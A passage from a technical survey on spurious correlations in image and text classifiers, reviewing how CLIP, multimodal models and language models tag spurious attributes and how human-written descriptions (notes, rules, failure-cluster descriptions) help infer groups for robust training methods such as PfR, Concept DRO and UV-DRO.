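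The gains in tagging accuracy from a larger model can be small. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning*, replacing a small CLIP model (ResNet-50) with a large one (ViT-L/14) raised worst-group tagging accuracy by four points on Waterbirds, one on CelebA and less than half a point on MetaShift.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is a much larger study, but it tested class prediction, not tagging. It covered 194 public models that match images to text as CLIP does, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The datasets included ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars, which shows city and country cars against city or country backgrounds. Each UrbanCars picture also contains a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so the dataset has two spurious attributes (background and object) and eight groups. The table shows how closely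 the models' ranking by size, or by amount of training data, matched their ranking by accuracy (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often newer and trained on better data, so size may not explain the correlation on CelebA. Sarridis and colleagues therefore made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. Its worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars, although it did better in about half the comparisons on UrbanCars. Replacing the original prompts with 80 prompt templates raised the correlation with size on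 UrbanCars to only 0.19.

Training data mattered more. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The study attributes this gap to the filtering alone, but the two sets of models also differ in design.

The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on UrbanCars images where both cues agreed with the class, but only 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models make more use of context. If so, larger models may also be better at tagging context, which would fit what Setlur and colleagues found.

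*From What to How* (2025) reported a more favourable result for larger CLIP models, which were consistently better at separating images of a class from images that contain only a misleading cue for it. The study measured how well the models ranked images. Unlike worst-group accuracy, ranking does not depend on a cut-off, so a model can improve on one measure without improving on the other.

### Why the background can be easier than the bird

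Setlur and colleagues explain their results with a simplified model of contrastive pretraining, the kind of training that produced CLIP. Each image has a class $y$ (+1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird) and an attribute $c$ (+1 for water, −1 for land). The two agree with probability $p$. The image itself consists of three parts:

$$x_r \sim N(y, \sigma_r^2), \qquad x_c = c, \qquad x_n \sim N(0, \sigma_n^2 I)$$

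The part $x_r$ carries the class but is noisy, $x_c$ shows the attribute exactly, and $x_n$ is irrelevant noise. The four captions are equally common and can be written as "waterbird", "landbird", "water" and "land". Each accompanies images drawn at random from those it fits.

Training chooses an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\omega$ to minimise

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\!\left[\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\!\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top \omega(t)\right)^2\right]$$

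The first term rewards similar vectors for an image and its own caption. The second penalises similarity between images and captions paired at random.

Now suppose that $p$ is 0.95. Then 95% of the images captioned "waterbird" show water, and 95% of those captioned "water" show a waterbird. The two captions accompany nearly the same images, so the text encoder gains little by separating them. The derivation captures this in a matrix of overlaps between captions:

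| | waterbird | water | land | landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **waterbird** | $1$ | $p$ | $1-p$ | $0$ |
| **water** | $p$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1-p$ |
| **land** | $1-p$ | $0$ | $1$ | $p$ |
| **landbird** | $0$ | $1-p$ | $p$ | $1$ |

The best text features are the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, 2, belongs to a feature that is the same for every caption. The next, $2p$, belongs to a feature that separates "waterbird" and "water" from "landbird" and "land". A feature that separates "waterbird" from "water" has an eigenvalue of $2(1-p)$. With $p$ at 0.95, the three eigenvalues are 2, 1.9 and 0.1. Setlur and colleagues limit the encoders to two features, so the text encoder keeps the first two and gives "waterbird" and "water" identical vectors.

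Because the class captions and the attribute captions have the same vectors, both zero-shot predictions depend on the sign of one score:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + 1}}\, x_r + \cos\theta \; x_c$$

Training determines the angle $\theta$, which shrinks as the class feature gets noisier or the correlation gets stronger, shifting weight from the bird to the background. For a waterbird on land, $x_c$ is −1, so the score is negative unless $x_r$ is very large. A negative score gives the correct tag, "land", but the wrong class, "landbird".

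The resulting worst-group errors, for constants $c_1, c_2 > 0$, are

$$\text{class: } \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}(-c_1 p\,\sigma_r), \qquad \text{attribute: } \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}(c_2 p\,\sigma_r)$$

The function erfc equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 as its argument grows. As $p\,\sigma_r$ increases, the error for the attribute therefore approaches zero, while the error for the class rises above one half, which is worse than guessing. In this model, more pretraining data of the same kind cannot solve the problem, because the result holds even with unlimited data.

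The proof rests on strong assumptions:

- Both encoders are linear and the result for captions uses only two features.
- Each caption names the bird or the background, never both.
- The attribute is perfectly visible, while the class feature is noisy enough to be unreliable.
- Class and attribute are as strongly correlated in the pretraining data as in the task.
- The loss is a mathematically convenient relative of the one used for CLIP.

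Real captions such as "a duck on a lake" violate the second assumption, and MetaShift, where the animal is easier to recognise than the setting, appears to violate the third. CLIP also does better than the theory predicts, so the theory explains the direction of the difference better than its size. If one score determined both answers, every correctly tagged waterbird on land would be misclassified, and the two accuracies in that group would add up to 100%. Even the measured worst-group figures, 59.4% and 90.6%, add up to 150%, so CLIP must have some information about the bird that is separate from the background.

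### Turning tags into groups

Setlur and colleagues built a training method, Prompting for Robustness (PfR), on the finding that CLIP tags well. It has two stages:

1. A person describes the spurious attribute in words. The vision-language model tags every training example from that description, which gives the inferred groups.
2. Group DRO trains a classifier on the inferred groups.

For images, the classifier is a linear layer on CLIP's frozen features. PfR resembles the last steps of B2T, except that a person, rather than a keyword search, supplies the attribute. PfR's worst-group accuracy came close to that of Group DRO with true group labels.

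When a minority group is very small, even an accurate tagger can fill it mostly with images that don't belong there. Suppose a tagger labels the background correctly for 90% of the images in every group of the Waterbirds training set. It finds about 50 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it also tags about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as "land". The inferred group of 156 images has a recall (the share of true members that it includes) of 90%, but a precision (the share of its images that are true members) of only 32%. On the standard validation set, where half the waterbirds are on land, the same tagger would have a precision of 90%, so a tagging score is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of groups.

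### Showing the attribute instead of naming it

Concept DRO replaces the text prompt with example images. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, call such a set of images a concept. The images can come from a search engine or an image generator and don't need to show any birds. The method works as follows for Waterbirds:

1. Train a network on the birds by standard training and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor.
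2. Generate 50 pictures of land scenes and 50 of water scenes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the features of the two sets. Its weights form a vector that points from water towards land.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and the features of each training and validation image.
5. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian curves to these scores. Images assigned to the curve with the higher mean get the tag "land", and the rest get "water".
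6. Run Group DRO on the inferred groups, and use the inferred labels of the validation images to choose the final model.

The feature extractor is the biased network itself, which helps here because a network that relies on the background must have learned to represent it.

Yang and colleagues report how well the inferred labels match the true ones, averaged within each dataset. One set of figures is for validation images and the other is apparently for training images. The table also includes a dataset of digits in five colours, where colour is the spurious attribute.

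| Dataset | Training: precision | Training: recall | Validation: precision | Validation: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 87.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Waterbirds | 76.3% | 83.9% | 88.6% | 86.4% |
| CelebA | 78.0% | 78.5% | 85.2% | 82.3% |

On Waterbirds, precision is 12 points lower in training but recall is only 2.5 points lower, as expected given the small minority groups. These averages can't be compared directly with CLIP's worst-group tagging accuracy, and they don't show which group has the most errors.

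### Choosing the words and the cut-off

Yang and colleagues varied the image generator's prompts to imitate users with different levels of knowledge about the dataset, and measured the effect on worst-group accuracy after retraining.

| Source of the example images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Specific prompts, such as "bamboo trees" or "female celebrity face" | 88.5% | 87.9% |
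| Looser prompts, such as "landbird habitat" or "female celebrity" | 80.1% | 87.2% |
| Generic prompts, such as "land background" or "female person" | 53.1% | 75.6% |

The paper's claim that Concept DRO is robust to the quality of the concept images is fair for the looser CelebA prompts but not for Waterbirds, where generic prompts gave a lower result than standard training (62.6%). The phrase "land background" names the right attribute, but the generated scenes probably didn't look enough like the bamboo and broadleaf forests in the dataset. The number of images mattered less. Four were enough to beat a method that finds groups by clustering, and 40 brought results close to those of methods that use group labels for validation.

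Wording may also explain why two papers measured such different tagging accuracies for the same CLIP model. The 90.6% on Waterbirds came from the prompts "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest", while the 72.0% came from "a photo of a bird" followed by "on water" or "in a forest". "In front of" is the better description because the makers of Waterbirds pasted the birds onto the scenes, and few look like they are floating on the water. The papers may also have tested different parts of the dataset, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

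A common precaution against one badly chosen phrase is to use several prompts for each value. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) uses five for each background, including "forest", "mountain" and "terrain" for land and "ocean", "lake" and "river" for water. Some of these words, however, describe scenes that Waterbirds was not built from. Looking at a sample of the images, or at B2T's keywords, would help in choosing better ones.

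Even with good prompts, the tags depend on a cut-off. With two prompts, CLIP tags an image as "water" when

$$\cos(u, v_{\text{water}}) - \cos(u, v_{\text{land}}) > b$$

where $u$ is the image's vector, the two $v$ are the prompts' vectors and $b$ is normally zero. If the water prompt happens to fit every photograph slightly better, zero is the wrong place to cut. Many land images then get the tag "water", even if the scores separate the two backgrounds perfectly. Raising $b$ removes false "water" tags at the cost of missing some true ones.

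Concept DRO fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores to choose the cut-off, rather than fixing it in advance. This needs no true labels and works well when the scores form two distinct peaks, as they did for Waterbirds and CelebA. But the method always returns two groups, even if the scores have only one peak and any division would be arbitrary.

### Tests of newer models

CLIP dates from 2021, and its obvious successors as taggers are multimodal language models, which answer questions about an image in words. No one appears to have published how accurately the leading models of late 2026 tag the images in each group of Waterbirds or CelebA. Tests of somewhat older models on other images, published in 2025 and 2026, give a rough idea.

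Vision-language models tag simple visible attributes well. *EquiSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two human annotators on 600 generated images, and the model agreed with each of them at least 97.8% of the time on gender and on whether the person wore glasses. Race, which had five categories, was harder. CLIP agreed with people on only about 50% to 55% of the images. GPT-4o agreed with one annotator on about 95% and with the other on 83% to 86%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 79% to 80%. With this much disagreement, measured accuracy depends heavily on which person's labels are treated as correct.

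*FaceBench* (2025) tested twelve multimodal models on questions about faces. Eleven of them scored between 90% and 97% on gender, but GPT-4o scored only 70%, which differs sharply from its result in *EquiSteer*. Some of the photographs had low resolution, but the other models scored well on the same images, so image quality alone does not explain GPT-4o's low score. On questions about hair, all twelve scored between 54% and 69%.

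Finer distinctions are hard for newer models too. In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 labelled 18 attributes of clothing, such as fabric, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 61.1%. It did worse at recognising when an attribute did not apply, scoring 37.1%. The result was better in *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), where a human checker agreed with 92.3% of 1,040 automatically assigned values for objects in generated pictures.

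A model that over-reports an attribute is a particular risk for small groups. In *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?*, Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the definitions of 67 attributes and asked whether each was present in each of 8,000 photographs. The models rarely missed an attribute that human annotators had marked, but they often reported ones the annotators had not. Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched the human labels best, with an F1 score above 0.6 for 55 of the 67 attributes.

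Some of these apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. For each of five attributes, Hrynenko and colleagues inspected 50 images that all three models had labelled "present" and the annotator had labelled "absent". The models were right in 64% of cases about whether a person's age group was visible, but in only 18% for gender and 22% for hair colour. Many of the models' real errors involved statues, drawings and dolls.

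Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are also known to be inconsistent and sometimes wrong. A tagger that disagrees with 3% of CelebA's gender labels may therefore be wrong on fewer than 3% of the images, and small differences between the highest-scoring taggers may reflect errors in the labels.

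## What can human-written descriptions contribute?

PfR needs only one sentence naming the spurious attribute, but whoever writes it must already know which attribute matters. People who don't know the attribute in advance can instead describe each cluster of a model's failures or write a note on every training example. Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) tested the last option, which is the most laborious, in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*. They trained on the notes without sorting the examples into groups.

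### Notes about a missing variable

Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. The model may fail on former smokers, who are often underweight but still at high risk. If the data recorded smoking, training could guard against a change in the share of smokers. The data does not record smoking, so an annotator looks at each patient's features and diagnosis and suggests what else might explain them. For an underweight patient with heart disease, the annotator might suggest smoking.

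The features are $x$, the class is $y$ and the unmeasured variable is $c$. The annotator must see $y$ as well as $x$. In a simulation, guesses of $c$ made without $y$ did not improve robustness. The final classifier uses only $x$, so nobody has to write notes on new examples.

The main experiments used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first experiment, workers saw a handwritten digit with its correct label and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" Nobody told them which transformations were possible. Answers included "rotated 180 degrees" and "cut off at the bottom half". In the second experiment, workers read a description of a New York police stop, including whether it led to an arrest, and wrote which factors they thought explained the outcome. Some mentioned drug dealing, and others mentioned racism.

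Sent2Vec turned each note into a vector, placing notes with similar meanings close together. The distance between two examples' notes was the cosine distance between their vectors, averaged over two sets of notes. "Rotated 180 degrees" is therefore close to "it was rotated" and far from "erased on the bottom half". This method doesn't require anyone to name an attribute, list its values or choose a cut-off.

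### The UV-DRO objective

Group DRO needs a fixed list of groups. UV-DRO (distributionally robust optimisation over unmeasured variables) instead minimises the loss of the worst subpopulation above a certain size:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}_\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid x, c\big]\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_\alpha$ contains every subpopulation, defined by $x$ and $c$, that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the training distribution. The inner expectation averages the loss over the classes that occur with the same $x$ and $c$. Without this step, the worst subpopulation could be all the misclassified examples, whether or not they had anything in common.

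Few real examples share exactly the same $x$ and $c$, so the inner average can't be computed directly. Srivastava and colleagues assume that similar examples have similar expected losses, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\ell_i - \sum_j (B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\right)^{1/2} + \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i,j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert + \lVert c_i - c_j\rVert\big)B_{ij} + \eta$$

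over $\theta$, $\eta \ge 0$ and $B_{ij} \ge 0$. Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and the subscript $+$ sets negative values to zero. The number $\eta$ is a cut-off below which losses are ignored. $B_{ij}$ moves loss from example $i$ to example $j$, at a cost that grows with the distance between their features and notes. The constant $L$ sets the price.

A single badly classified digit has little influence on training if its neighbours are classified well, because its loss can be transferred to them at a small penalty. If the model fails on most images with notes about rotation, their losses can't be transferred without a large penalty, so training concentrates on those images.

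### When the notes are good enough

The method rests on four conditions:

- Once $x$ and $c$ are known, the class must depend on them in the same way in training and in use. In a causal graph, this holds if $x$ and $c$ together block every path between the class and whatever determines which examples are in the training set.
- The population the model will face must make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. A training set with no rotated digits would give the method nothing to work with.
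- Expected loss must vary smoothly with the features and the notes.
- The notes must reflect the true variable.

The last condition does not require annotators to name the variable. Suppose that $f$ translates true values into notes and $g$ translates notes back into true values. Let $K_f$ and $K_g$ be the most that each translation stretches distances, and let $A_f$ and $A_g$ measure how far the translations are from what annotators wrote and from the true values. If $R$ is the worst-case risk under the true variable, $R^*$ its lowest possible value and $M$ the largest possible loss, the model $\bar\theta$ trained on the notes satisfies

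$$R(\bar\theta) - R^* \;\le\; (K_f K_g - 1)\,R^* + \frac{LM}{\alpha}\big(K_g A_f + A_g\big)$$

The first term accounts for distorted distances, as when one worker writes "turned" and another writes "rotated", and the second accounts for noisy notes. To limit both, Srivastava and colleagues had each worker annotate many examples and averaged over several notes per example.

The bound gets looser as the protected group gets smaller. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so $1/\alpha$ is 5. Protecting a group as rare as waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.012, which raises $1/\alpha$ to about 86. The bound is only an upper limit, but it suggests that rare groups need cleaner notes.

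### Rotated digits and police stops

The digit experiment used 4,000 training images, about a tenth of them rotated by 180 degrees and a tenth partly hidden. Every test image was rotated. The police experiment used 2,000 training stops, a fifth from Brooklyn and the rest from Manhattan, and tested only on Brooklyn stops. The unmeasured variable was the transformation in the digit experiment and the location in the police experiment. All the classifiers were logistic regressions.

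| Training method | Accuracy, rotated digits | Accuracy, Brooklyn stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43% | 60.5% |
| UV-DRO, shuffled notes | 42% | no gain |
| UV-DRO, workers' notes | 48% | 62% |
| UV-DRO, true variable | 52% | about 64% |

The notes provided a little over half of the possible gain on digits and somewhat less than half on police stops. Shuffling the notes among examples removed the gain, so their content mattered. Shuffling only some of them lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to the share shuffled.

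These results are modest, and the changes were easy to describe. Even with the notes, the digit classifier was wrong more often than right. Rotation was equally likely for every digit, so it isn't a spurious attribute in the usual sense. It changes which digit an image represents, since a rotated 6 looks like a 9. The accuracies are averages over all rotated digits or all Brooklyn stops rather than worst-group accuracies, so they can't be compared with the Waterbirds results.

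It is less clear what the police notes captured. A classifier predicted the location of a stop with 61.3% accuracy from the recorded features alone, 64.8% from the features and the words in the notes, and 65.9% from the features and the arrest outcome. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the notes contain extra information about location. But the workers knew the arrest outcome when they wrote the notes, so some or all of the extra information may have come from this class label.

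### Turning an explanation into a rule

UV-DRO needs a note for every training example. A rule extracted from one explanation can label thousands. Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, built a system called BabbleLabble that does this for text. One of its tasks was to decide whether a news sentence implies that two people are married. It works in five steps:

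1. A person labels a sentence and explains why, for example "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."
2. A parser with 200 rule templates turns the explanation into several candidate rules. Each rule outputs 1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for no opinion.
3. Filters discard any rule that gives the wrong answer on the sentence it came from, gives every sentence the same answer or duplicates another rule.
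4. The surviving rules vote on many unlabelled sentences. The system estimates a weight for each rule from how often it agrees with the others.
5. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels.

If rule $i$ outputs $\lambda_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the combined vote amounts to

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i$$

On the marriage task, 30 explanations gave an F1 score of 50.1, compared with 41.8 for 3,000 ordinary labels and 55.0 for 10,000. On a protein task, 300 labels were enough to outperform 30 explanations. Writing 30 explanations took about as long as giving 60 labels.

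The parser's errors had little effect on the F1 score. Before filtering, only 10% to 23% of its candidate rules were correct, compared with 84% to 89% afterward, and a perfect parser would have raised the average F1 score by just 0.2. The explanations themselves were a bigger limitation. One correctly parsed rule, which looked for "husband" right before the first person's name, was only 13.6% accurate.

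### When the rule labels a spurious attribute

BabbleLabble's rules label classes, and Hancock and colleagues did not infer groups or measure worst-group accuracy. A rule that labels a spurious attribute would have the same form, such as "negation, because the sentence contains 'never'", but three things would change.

First, the person would have to state the attribute's value for each explained example, because the first filter needs it and the dataset's class labels can't replace it.

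Second, a wrong attribute label would do a different kind of harm from a wrong class label, which trains the classifier to give a wrong answer. The example would keep its class label but be put in the wrong group, so it would get the wrong weight.

Third, a rule could detect the class but appear to detect the attribute. Suppose someone explains a "water" tag by pointing to webbed feet. If the resulting rule picked out waterbirds perfectly, it would get the background wrong only in the minority groups, so it would agree with good rules most of the time and receive a high weight. Filtering within each class should catch this rule, because it would give every waterbird the same tag.

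*Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to this use. Developers mark important subsets with rules written in code rather than sentences, such as a brightness threshold for night scenes. The network learns to recognise each subset and adjust its predictions there, and it does not need the rules after training. On driving data, F1 scores rose by up to 15.6 points on individual subsets and 2.3 points overall. The method assumes that the rules are noisy, but it adds capacity to the network instead of reweighting groups.

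A written rule can also correct predictions directly. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), a developer writes a patch as a sentence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". Developers can edit these patches without retraining the model each time, but they must first know what the model gets wrong.

### Describing clusters of failures

Describing each cluster of failures is a middle option between writing one sentence for the dataset and writing a note on every example. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often such descriptions are right. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of photographs and described where they thought an object-recognition model failed. The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's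 accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for clusters found by the Domino algorithm, 49% for clusters found by the PlaneSpot algorithm, and 35% for random samples of errors. Grouping the errors first seems to help, although only Domino's advantage over random samples was statistically significant.

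A description that fits the pictures can still be wrong about the model. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a cluster matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of clusters. The algorithms select images with errors, so a cluster may contain the few pictures of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and none that it got right. The three people who described each cluster also often disagreed, all giving the same explanation for only 25% of clusters.

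Reports from users have similar problems. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, asked workers why a model had failed to tell whether people were wearing glasses. A worker might blame clear frames when the model had actually failed because the glasses sat low on the face. Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend testing each explanation on new or edited images. Users also sometimes report correct behavior as an error. In *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026), 28% of the errors trainees reported were cases in which the system had correctly enforced a protocol they found difficult.

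### The cost of each kind of description

| What people write | Measured effort | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence for the dataset | No published timing | A wrong or vague attribute affects every group label |
| One description per failure cluster | 2.5 to 4.6 minutes each (Johnson and colleagues) | The description fits the images but not the cause of the errors |
| One note per example | About 1.7 minutes each (Cabrera and colleagues) | The note omits the variable, repeats the class or varies in wording |

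At these rates, describing ten clusters would take less than an hour. Writing one note on each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images would take about 133 hours, and writing two, as in UV-DRO, about 266. These totals may be too high, because explaining a failure probably takes longer than noting a rotation, but Srivastava and colleagues also limited their training sets because of the cost.

Writing notes on every example makes sense only while the attribute is unknown. Once someone has identified it, marking each image "water" or "land" gives true group labels, and Hancock and colleagues' timings suggest that this would take about half as long as writing a sentence. It makes sense to describe a few clusters first, test the descriptions on new images, and then write the single sentence that a tagger needs.

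People can also describe the class instead of the spurious attribute. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), people described what defines each class, and a vision-language model used the descriptions to judge which parts of an image should count. Worst-group accuracy rose on skin and knee images with no loss of overall accuracy. The method needs only one description per class, and nobody has to suspect a spurious attribute beforehand.

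### Human and machine descriptions compared

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) offers the nearest comparison of human and machine descriptions. People used a tool called AdaVision to search for images, see where a classifier failed and refine their descriptions. A strong classifier (ViT-H/14) failed on 28.5% of new images matching those descriptions. It failed on 7% to 9% of those matching Domino's automatic captions, even after the researchers excluded captions that were nonsensical or missed the object. But the people and Domino described different failures, and only the people could test and revise what they wrote. The result favours checking descriptions against new images, whether people or machines write them.

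Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on 600 images from the human-described groups. Accuracy on new images from those groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning on 600 generic images instead raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the gain came from extra data alone. Cabrera and colleagues collected new images for the weaknesses that developers found in the workers' reports, and these images helped more than ordinary extra images. Neither study used the descriptions to infer group labels for existing training data.

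No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared human and machine descriptions of the same classifier failures, or to have retrained a classifier with groups inferred from user-written reports. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared two automated tools. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), people accepted or rejected altered images but wrote no descriptions. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) prompts a language model to judge whether two experts describe the same failure in generated text. A similar check could match human and machine descriptions of the same misclassified images. Retraining a classifier on the groups inferred from each set of descriptions would show which set raised worst-group accuracy more.

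## Can language models label spurious attributes in text datasets?

A language model can read text directly, so labelling a text dataset requires no captioner or image encoder. Its labels are more useful for some attributes than for others. In MultiNLI, the attribute is the presence of one of four negation words, which a simple program can find without error. In CivilComments, it is the mention of a demographic identity, which people had to judge. In reviews, it can be a topic such as food or music, which has no fixed vocabulary.

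### What counts as a true label

Sagawa and colleagues labelled negation in MultiNLI by searching for four words ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing"). The labels follow this definition exactly, but the definition is narrow. "He didn't leave" contains a negation but none of the four words, so its ground-truth label is "no negation", whereas a language model that correctly classified the sentence by its meaning would label it "negation".

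The groups depend on which words count as negation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a longer list that includes "not", "don't" and "can't". It matched 32% of contradictions, compared with 16% for the four-word list. But a match was weaker evidence of contradiction, since only 53% of the matching pairs were contradictions, compared with 76% for the four-word list. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) groups MultiNLI by genre instead of negation.

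The CivilComments labels come from crowd workers. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the full collection has about 2 million comments, 22% of which have identity labels. Whether a comment about the Vatican mentions Christians is a matter of judgement, so a model that disagrees with the crowd workers may be right. The identities also overlap, according to *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes CivilComments. For example, one comment can mention both women and Muslims.

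A language model is therefore little help on MultiNLI, because a word search produces the true labels for free. It could be more useful for the 78% of comments that have no identity labels.

### Llama 2 as a tagger

Setlur and colleagues tested Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, on both datasets without further training. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Target of the prompt | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
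|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 59.3 | 85.8 | 76.5 | 84.8 |
| Class, with an instruction to ignore the attribute | 52.8 | 87.4 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Class and attribute together | 54.3 | 86.6 | 75.7 | 82.9 |
| Attribute | 86.7 | 92.7 | 92.4 | 96.2 |

As with CLIP, worst-group accuracy was higher for the attribute than for the class, by 27 points on CivilComments and 16 on MultiNLI. The pattern also held across the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As model size increased, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed for the attribute but not for the class.

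The CivilComments experiment does not cleanly test the instruction to ignore the attribute, because the ordinary class prompt already told the model to ignore religion, race and gender. The other version added that the model was not biased by them. Putting 128 labelled examples in the prompt also failed to improve worst-group accuracy, which barely changed on CivilComments and fell on MultiNLI.

Setlur and colleagues tagged each comment by asking three questions, about religion, race and gender, and requiring a one-word answer to each. One word cannot record that a comment mentions both Christians and Muslims, and no question covers LGBTQ identities. Setlur and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three answers into a single accuracy figure, so the 86.7% may not apply to all eight identities in the benchmark.

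On MultiNLI, as on Waterbirds, even a small error rate matters for the minority groups. Suppose the tagger is wrong on 3.8% of the pairs in every group, its average error rate. It would correctly tag about 1,463 of the 1,521 entailments with negation, but it would also tag about 2,567 of the 67,376 entailments without negation as having it, so only 36% of the inferred group would belong there. Even so, retraining on Llama 2's tags gave worst-group accuracy within three points of retraining on true labels on both datasets.

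Newer models still make mistakes on attributes that a program can check. Ravuru and Srivastava compared three language models with programs on ten simple features, using 99 sentence pairs for each. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, agreed with the programs 93.9% of the time, and two smaller Gemini models agreed 86.4% and 79.3% of the time. Qwen3-32B spotted keywords almost perfectly (99.5%) but was less reliable when a feature combined two conditions or included a "not" (84.8%).

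### Labelling topics

Word lists fail when many different words express the same attribute. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) use food as an example in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. If most training reviews of burgers and salsa are positive, a classifier may also predict that a review of a Thai steak is positive, even if "Thai steak" never occurred in training.

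They used GPT-3.5 to label such concepts in reviews of films, restaurants and shoes, and in a set of yes-or-no questions:

1. GPT-3.5 names the concepts in each text.
2. The researchers count the answers and choose two or three frequent concepts that should not affect the class, such as music in film reviews.
3. GPT-3.5 reads each text again, with five worked examples, and selects the concepts it contains from that short list.
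4. It repeats step 3, and the researchers keep only the labels on which both runs agree.

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's labels on CeBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with human concept labels. The model matched the human label for "service" 90.4% of the time, while five human annotators agreed with one another 92.9% of the time on average. This is encouraging, but it covers one concept in one dataset, and service is easier to recognise than the "style" of a shoe. Checking that two runs agree also offers limited protection against wrong labels, because the same model can make the same mistake twice.

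The labels made it possible to measure how much a classifier relies on a concept. For two classes, the measure is

$$\text{Bias} = (A^{+}_{\text{with}} - A^{+}_{\text{without}}) - (A^{-}_{\text{with}} - A^{-}_{\text{without}})$$

where $A^{+}$ is accuracy on positive texts, $A^{-}$ is accuracy on negative texts, and the subscripts refer to texts with and without the concept. Suppose that mentioning music raises accuracy on positive reviews by 3 points and lowers it on negative reviews by 9. The bias is then 12 points. Overall accuracy partly hides this, because the gain in one class offsets the loss in the other.

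A small classifier, DistilBERT, had a bias of 12.1 points for music in film reviews and 11.6 for style in shoe reviews. Its accuracy was less than three points lower on film reviews that mention music than on the rest. Random labelling errors would mix texts with and without the concept, making such biases look smaller than they are. Errors that depend on a review's sentiment could distort the measure in either direction.

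Zhou and colleagues then tried three remedies. One masks the ten words most closely associated with the concept. Another discards examples until the concept is equally common in both classes. The third uses GPT-3.5 to add the concept to texts from the class where it is rare, for example by adding a sentence about the café to a negative review of a zoo. The table shows the remaining bias in points.

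| Training data | Music (films) | Style (shoes) | Colour (shoes) | Average size, eight concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.1 | 11.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Ten words masked | 8.3 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Downsampled | 7.7 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Generated texts added | 4.1 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

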